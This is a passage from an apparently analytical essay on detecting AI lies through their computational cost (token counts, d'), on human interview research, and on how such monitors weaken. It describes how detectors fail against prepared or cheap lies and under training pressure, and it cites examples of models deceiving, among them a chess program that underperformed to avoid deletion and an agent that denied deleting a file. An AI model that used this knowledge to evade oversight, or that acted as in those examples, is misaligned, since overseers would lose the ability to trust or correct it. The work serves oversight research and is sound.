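Hollinsworth and colleagues' method of collecting data strengthens the doubt. In their main experiments, the detectors were trained on answers written by people or other models. The model whose activations the detectors read had not composed those lies, so its activations could not reflect the work of composing them. Yet this arrangement produced the most accurate detectors, which suggests that they were probably not detecting the effort of making up a lie.

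None of the models reasoned before answering, so there were no reasoning tokens to count. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may make deception harder for activation-based detectors to find.

### Measuring the trend directly

A direct test would use models of several sizes from one family, trained as similarly as possible. Researchers would choose questions that all the models can answer correctly, collect lies and truthful answers to each question, and report the absolute gap, the relative gap and d'. They would also have to report how often each model wrote no reasoning at all, because zero has no logarithm and those cases would otherwise drop out of the analysis.

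They could then repeat the test with harder questions for the larger models, chosen so that truthful answers took every model about 200 tokens. If d' fell with size on the original questions but held steady on the matched ones, lying would still take extra work when a model was near the limit of its ability, and overseers could keep up by asking harder questions. If d' fell on both, the effort needed to lie would be falling faster than the effort needed to tell the truth, and harder questions of the same kind would not be enough.

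## What a weakened detector still offers overseers

If training or growing capability narrows the cost gap without closing it, a cost-based detector keeps some of its value. How much depends on d' and on what overseers do with a flagged answer.

Suppose the costs of lies and truthful answers follow normal curves of equal width, and overseers set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of truthful answers. The threshold then sits 2.33 standard deviations above the average truthful answer, and

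true positive rate = Φ(d' − 2.33)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that falls below a point x standard deviations above its average. The table applies this to 10,000 answers, of which 100 are lies.

| d' | Lies flagged | Truthful answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 | 99 | 43% |
| 1.5 | 20 | 99 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 99 | 3% |

### What a flag is good for

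Acting on a single answer requires the most accuracy. Even with a d' of 3, more than half of the flags would be false, so a flag alone could justify a minor precaution, such as holding a payment until someone has checked it, but not shutting down an agent. Flags are more often correct where lies are common. If 10 per cent of the answers were lies, 89 per cent of the flags would be correct.

With a d' of 1.5, the detector can still help overseers choose which answers to review. It would flag 119 answers, including 20 lies, whereas 119 answers picked at random would include about one lie. Reviewers with more time could lower the threshold until the false positive rate reached 10 per cent. They would then read about 1,050 answers and find 59 of the 100 lies.

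A detector this weak can also catch a model that lies repeatedly. If each lie has a 20 per cent chance of being flagged, the detector has an 89 per cent chance of flagging at least one of ten lies. But this assumes that the detector misses each lie independently. If a model has prepared all ten in the same way, the detector may miss them all. An honest model would also have a 10 per cent chance of at least one flag in ten answers.

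A detector with a d' of 0.5 is better suited to comparing groups of answers than to judging single ones. Overseers could compare a model's answers when it has a reason to lie with its answers to the same questions when it has none. If every answer in one group were a lie, about 63 answers per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If only a tenth were lies, overseers would need about 6,300 per group. Morales and colleagues measured group differences, which are evidence for this use, but they did not test the other two uses.

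Overseers can also ask the same question many times and average the costs, but this removes only the variation between repeated answers. If half of the variance comes from differences between questions, no amount of repetition can raise a d' of 0.5 above about 0.7. To raise it further, overseers have to widen the gap in average cost between deceptive and honest answers.

### Asking questions that liars do not expect

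Psychologists have tried to do this with people. *Outsmarting the Liars*, an early statement of the approach, proposed questions that demand more mental effort from liars than from truth-tellers. An interviewer might ask something unexpected, ask for the story in reverse order, or give the person a second task to do while answering.

The evidence is best for unexpected questions. Melis, Ursino and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies*, gave 30 students five minutes to memorize a false identity, while another 30 kept their own. An interviewer then asked each student 36 questions: twelve with answers the interviewer could check, such as the current month; twelve about details on the identity sheet, such as the month of birth; and twelve that required working something out from those details, such as a zodiac sign. The table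 shows the average delay before an answer and the difference between the groups in standard deviations (d).

| Questions | Honest group | Lying group | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable facts | 0.82 s | 1.21 s | 0.87 |
| Expected | 0.77 s | 1.36 s | 1.10 |
| Unexpected | 1.72 s | 5.90 s | 2.48 |

The liars had prepared for the expected questions, and d was more than twice as large for the unexpected ones. If each person's average delay follows a normal curve with the standard deviations that Melis and colleagues report, a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest people would catch about 24 per cent of liars on the expected questions and 86 per cent on the unexpected ones. These figures are for averages over twelve answers, so a single answer would reveal less.

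Honest people also slowed down on unexpected questions. An interviewer who kept the threshold from the expected questions would flag nearly half of the honest group. Anyone who uses unexpected questions to widen the gap between liars and honest people therefore needs to know how long honest people take to answer them.

The experiment probably overstates how well the method would work on a practised impostor. The liars had five minutes to learn their identity, which is long enough to memorize a date of birth, but someone who had used the identity for a year would also know the zodiac sign. A statistical classifier separated liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy, but Melis and colleagues tested it only on other students in the same experiment, where all the liars had learned one of two identities. They also cite an earlier study of false identities in which the amount of detail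 in answers did not help separate liars from truth-tellers, even on unexpected questions.

### Reverse order and extra load

Asking people to tell a story in reverse order now looks less promising as a way to detect lies than it did in the studies Williams and colleagues cited. In *Does telling a story in reverse elicit cues to deceit?*, Brimbal, Jones and Quinby (2025) report a preregistered replication of one of the original experiments. Truth-tellers gave more detailed and plausible accounts than liars, but reversing the order did not widen the difference or help observers judge who was lying. The researchers measured what people said, not how long they took, so their result bears only indirectly on cost signals.

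Adding a second task does not reliably help either. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) combined 21 experiments on 792 people. Without added load, truthful answers took 1,019 ms and lies took 1,205 ms. Load slowed truthful answers to 1,054 ms but hardly affected lies, which took 1,201 ms, so the gap shrank from 186 to 147 ms. Only two of the experiments found a significantly wider gap under load, while eight found a significantly narrower one.

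More recent results are mixed. Brennan and Hutchison (2025), in *Reaction Time as an Actual and a Perceived Cue to Deception*, made students remember a pattern of dots while they answered questions about themselves. In the first experiment, with 75 students, lies took 353 ms longer than truthful answers when the pattern was hard and 181 ms longer when it was easy. The gap was larger with the hard pattern mostly because truthful answers were faster, which the theory does not predict. In the second experiment, with 155 students and more careful timing, the gaps were 436 and 455 ms.

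Brennan and Hutchison suspect that the students stopped thinking about the dots while they answered. They note that the two successful experiments in the earlier analysis interfered with the answers directly. One of them, by Williams and colleagues, gave liars more false answers to choose from. If they are right, liars should find an open question harder than a yes-or-no question paired with an unrelated task.

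### The dispute over the average benefit

Researchers also disagree about how much the approach as a whole improves lie detection. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) reviewed studies that imposed cognitive load, asked unexpected questions or encouraged people to say more. Average accuracy was 71 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for standard interviews. If accuracy was similar for lies and truths, that is a rise in d' from about 0.3 to 1.1.

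In *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach*, Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018) reanalysed the same data and found a much smaller advantage. They objected that the review mixed human judgements with statistical classification, that accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low, and that the least reliable data gave the strongest support. In their reply, *A re-analysis that supports our main results*, Vrij and colleagues rejected these criticisms but called the improvement modest and said their critics had reached the same conclusion.

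Much of the benefit may depend on knowing what to look for. In *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, Mac Giolla and Luke (2020) found that observers averaged 60 per cent accuracy with this approach, or 55 per cent after correcting for bias. Observers without guidance scored 52 per cent, while those who knew which cues to watch for scored 76 per cent. A cost-based detector resembles an informed observer because it measures one chosen cue. But they also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and there was little research on what happens when liars try to defeat the method.

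### How to question a model

The equivalent of an unexpected question for a model is one that only a liar would find hard, such as the earlier example of asking an agent which file it opened next. If an agent falsely reports that its software passed every test, an overseer could ask which test took longest or what the last warning said.

Wrong answers may expose a lying model even when its token count does not. In Melis and colleagues' experiment, people who lied got an average of 4.7 of the twelve unexpected questions wrong, compared with 0.9 for honest people.

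Overseers have an advantage over police interviewers, who can surprise a suspect with a given question only once. Overseers can save a model's state just after a suspicious claim, make a hundred copies, and ask each one a different question. No copy has access to the others' answers, so the answers will agree only if they come from the same memory or the same prepared story.

The closest equivalent to imposing load would be to limit a model's reasoning or make it do another task at the same time. A strict limit on reasoning tokens would hide the difference that a token count measures, because both lies and truthful answers would stop at the limit. It could also make the model less honest, if Yuan and colleagues' finding about reasoning and honesty applies. A second task might lengthen honest answers as much as lies, as it did for people. Open questions that require specific details seem a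 better choice.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether any of these methods restores the cost gap in a model trained to lie. Researchers could add them to the test of prepared lies described earlier.

### When surprise wears off

Unexpected questions stop working once a liar learns to expect them. According to a guide for investigators by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, preparation helps liars only when they correctly anticipate what an interviewer will ask. If developers reward a model for convincing answers to follow-up questions, the model gets practice at answering them. In people, such practice mainly reduced the effort of telling the practised lies, but a model might learn a false account complete enough to answer new questions too.

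Developers could reserve some questions for audits and never train on them. The reserved questions have to differ from the training questions in kind, not just in wording. A model that has practised saying which test took longest may find it easy to say which took second longest. The reserved questions can still leak if audit transcripts end up in later training data.

Overseers can check for this by writing new questions of the same difficulty for each audit and seeing whether the gap is wider on them. If the gap is small on both the old and new questions, the result is ambiguous, since the model may be telling the truth.

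### Keeping pressure off the cost signal

Models trained against a detector sometimes learned to evade it, so an obvious precaution is to keep its readings out of the reward. Developers can do this with an activation-based detector by not using it in training. That may not be enough for a cost-based detector that relies on token count, because ordinary length penalties put pressure on the count even if nobody thinks of it as a lie detector.

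Developers who want to keep the signal could exempt some kinds of questions from length penalties, though this would make answers longer. They could also watch a different signal, such as settling depth. But if the model starts doing its reasoning inside the network instead of in writing, the depth at which truthful answers settle could change as well, and overseers would have to measure it again.

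Choosing between finished models also creates optimization pressure. Suppose developers train many candidates, of which 80 per cent are honest, 15 per cent tell lies that take extra work, and 5 per cent tell lies that take none. If developers use the detector to reject all the models whose lies take extra work, the share of dishonest models falls from 20 to about 6 per cent. This helps, but the detector can't catch any of the remaining dishonest models, so a clean reading from the chosen model gives overseers no further reassurance.

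Keeping a detector out of model selection altogether means giving up that benefit. A compromise is to use one detector to choose models and another, based on a different signal, for the final audit. This also works only for a while, because if a model fails the audit, developers will presumably adjust and retrain until one passes, and the audit gradually becomes part of the selection. Overseers can avoid all such pressure only by never acting on the readings, which would make the detector useless. They can slow the process by acting on readings rarely, and by telling developers that a model failed without saying which answers led to the failure.

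### Measuring the gap on known lies

After each training run, overseers need to check whether the gap is still there. They can do this with little data by collecting lies and truthful answers to the same questions and recalculating d'. With 50 lies and 50 truthful answers, an estimate of 1.5 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 1.9. With 200 of each, the interval would be about 1.3 to 1.7. Setting the threshold takes more data, because only about ten in 1,000 truthful answers should exceed it.

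Getting answers that are definitely lies is much harder. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack clear examples of strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They discuss detectors in general, but each of their objections suggests a particular error in a measured cost gap.

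One difficulty is that a model may give a false answer by reflex, without planning to deceive. An opossum deceives predators this way when it plays dead, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be doing something similar. The gap measured on such answers could therefore be smaller than the gap for a strategic lie.

Role play could make a test overstate how many extra tokens a real lie takes, because a model that treats the test as fiction may use extra tokens to write the fiction. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, in which a secret service agent hides a security breach from the president. Gemini described the agent's posture and expression in its reply, as a novelist might. When the researchers showed it similar scenarios and asked who was likely to have written them, it often named an AI safety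 researcher.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to get the model to admit otherwise. They think its belief about its identity may have changed, which would make its answer a mistake rather than a lie. Counting such answers as lies would make the gap look smaller, because an honest mistake need not take any extra work.

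### Labels taken from the reasoning

Researchers often label a model's answer as a lie if its written reasoning contains a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues regard this as sound for current models, but they object that it labels an answer as honest whenever the model deceives without writing down its plan. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a detector would catch that kind of deception.

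The problem is worse for a detector that counts tokens, because identifying lies by their written plans selects the ones with extra tokens. Suppose truthful answers average 100 tokens, with a standard deviation of 50. Half of the lies include a written plan and average 200 tokens, while the other half have no written plan and average 100. Researchers who identify lies by their plans will measure a d' of about 2 and expect to catch 37 per cent of lies at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The detector would actually catch about 19 per cent, almost all of them with written plans.

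Smith and colleagues consider several other ways to obtain known lies. Researchers can train a false belief or a secret into a model, but they then have to check that the model really holds the belief, which is the original problem again. They can also study agents, whose actions may contradict what they say. An agent that deletes a file and then denies that the file ever existed gives better evidence of lying than a model that contradicts itself in conversation. But it is hard to find enough such cases and to rule out simpler explanations such as confusion.

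### Known lies of the wrong kind

Even with good labels, a detector may work only on the kinds of lie that researchers used to build it. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. In one setting, a chess program would be deleted if its rating rose above 1,200, so it had a reason to pick bad moves and defend them. In others, models agreed with a user's mistaken opinion, or gave a plausible explanation for an answer they had copied from a hint.

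The researchers trained Google's Gemma models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. On the kinds of lie included in the training, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. If the scores for lies and truthful answers follow normal curves of equal width, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of truthful answers would catch about half of the familiar lies but only 6 to 9 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

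Training a detector on one kind of lie sometimes helped it recognize another, but mainly when the two looked alike. A detector trained to recognize false claims of being unable to read pictures made of text characters also did well on the chess program. Detectors trained on other lies almost never recognized deliberate underperformance. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the models learned the surface features of each setting rather than a general sign of deceit.

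These detectors read text and did not measure cost, so the result does not apply directly to cost-based detection. A token count does not register a model's wording, which removes one source of the problem. But the cost of a lie probably also depends on its kind, since inventing a story takes more work than agreeing with a user. A d' measured on invented stories would therefore be weak evidence of how well the detector catches flattery.

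The examples may also be unsuitable for measuring cost as they stand. In many of them, the lie followed a longer prompt or a different question from the truthful answer, so any difference in token counts could come from the prompts. Researchers would need to match the prompts for length and complexity before using the data to measure a cost gap.

Labelling was also difficult. When GPT-5, another language model, reviewed the labels with access to the correct answers, it changed about 25 per cent of them. If a quarter of the labels in each group were wrong, the measured difference in average cost between lies and truthful answers would be half the true difference, and overseers might abandon a detector that still worked.

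### Checking a random sample

Overseers can rely less on artificial lies to measure the detector if they review a random sample of answers, including ones it did not flag. In the earlier case of 10,000 answers with a d' of 1.5, the detector flags 119 answers, and reviewers find 20 lies among them. They then check a random 1,000 of the remaining 9,881 answers and find eight more. This implies the detector missed about 80 lies, so it catches roughly 20 per cent of the lies the model tells in actual use.

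Eight is a small number, so the estimate is rough. A larger problem is that it depends on reviewers recognizing lies. They can check claims about files, tests or payments against the records, but they may have no way to check a model's claims about its own motives, and a random sample will miss the same lies as the rest of the review.

### Adding a detector that fails differently

A weak cost signal can still be useful alongside another detector. If two detectors each have a d' of 1.5 and the correlation between their errors is r, the average of their readings has

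combined d' = 1.5 × √(2 / (1 + r))

Two detectors with independent errors together catch 42 per cent of lies at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for either alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the pair catches only 23 per cent, so a second detector that makes mostly the same mistakes adds little.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning pairs poorly with a token count, because both fail when the model lies without writing any reasoning. An activation-based detector might still detect a trace of the truth then. Records of an agent's actions are a better complement still, since they don't depend on how the model produced its lie. Another option is a large model that hasn't been trained to detect lies. In Hopkins and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 just by reading transcripts, although some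 of the lies were easy to spot because the transcript included an instruction to lie.

### Why a low reading is not evidence of honesty

Averaging the two readings lets a low reading from the cost-based detector cancel out a high one from the second detector. Lies that a model has prepared produce these low readings. A safer rule is to flag an answer when either reading is high. The table compares the two rules at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, assuming that the detectors' errors are independent and that the second detector's d' stays at 1.5.

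| Cost of the model's lies | Caught by averaging | Caught by flagging if either is high |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than for truths (d' of 1.5) | 42% | 26% |
| Same as for truths | 10% | 15% |
| Lower than for truths (d' of −1.5) | 1% | 14% |

The safer rule catches fewer lies than averaging while the cost gap lasts, but more once the gap has closed. In the last row, averaging makes the other detector useless because every lie has a low cost reading that hides it. Such lies are plausible, since a large Qwen model reasoned less than usual when it contradicted itself in Wu and colleagues' puzzles.

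Smith and colleagues use an extreme case, a model that consists only of a table of stored answers, to show that a detector might find no common trace of deception inside a model. The same model would defeat a cost-based detector, because looking up a false answer takes as much work as looking up a true one. An overseer who already knew the right answer could still catch the lie without a detector.

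Overseers should therefore never skip a check because an answer has a low cost reading. If they did, the lies with the lowest readings would receive the least scrutiny, and any training that rewarded answers for passing review would favour them. A high reading can justify a closer look, but Smith and colleagues argue that a disruptive step, such as pausing a model's deployment, needs prior evidence that the detector works on strategic deception. No cost-based detector has that evidence yet.
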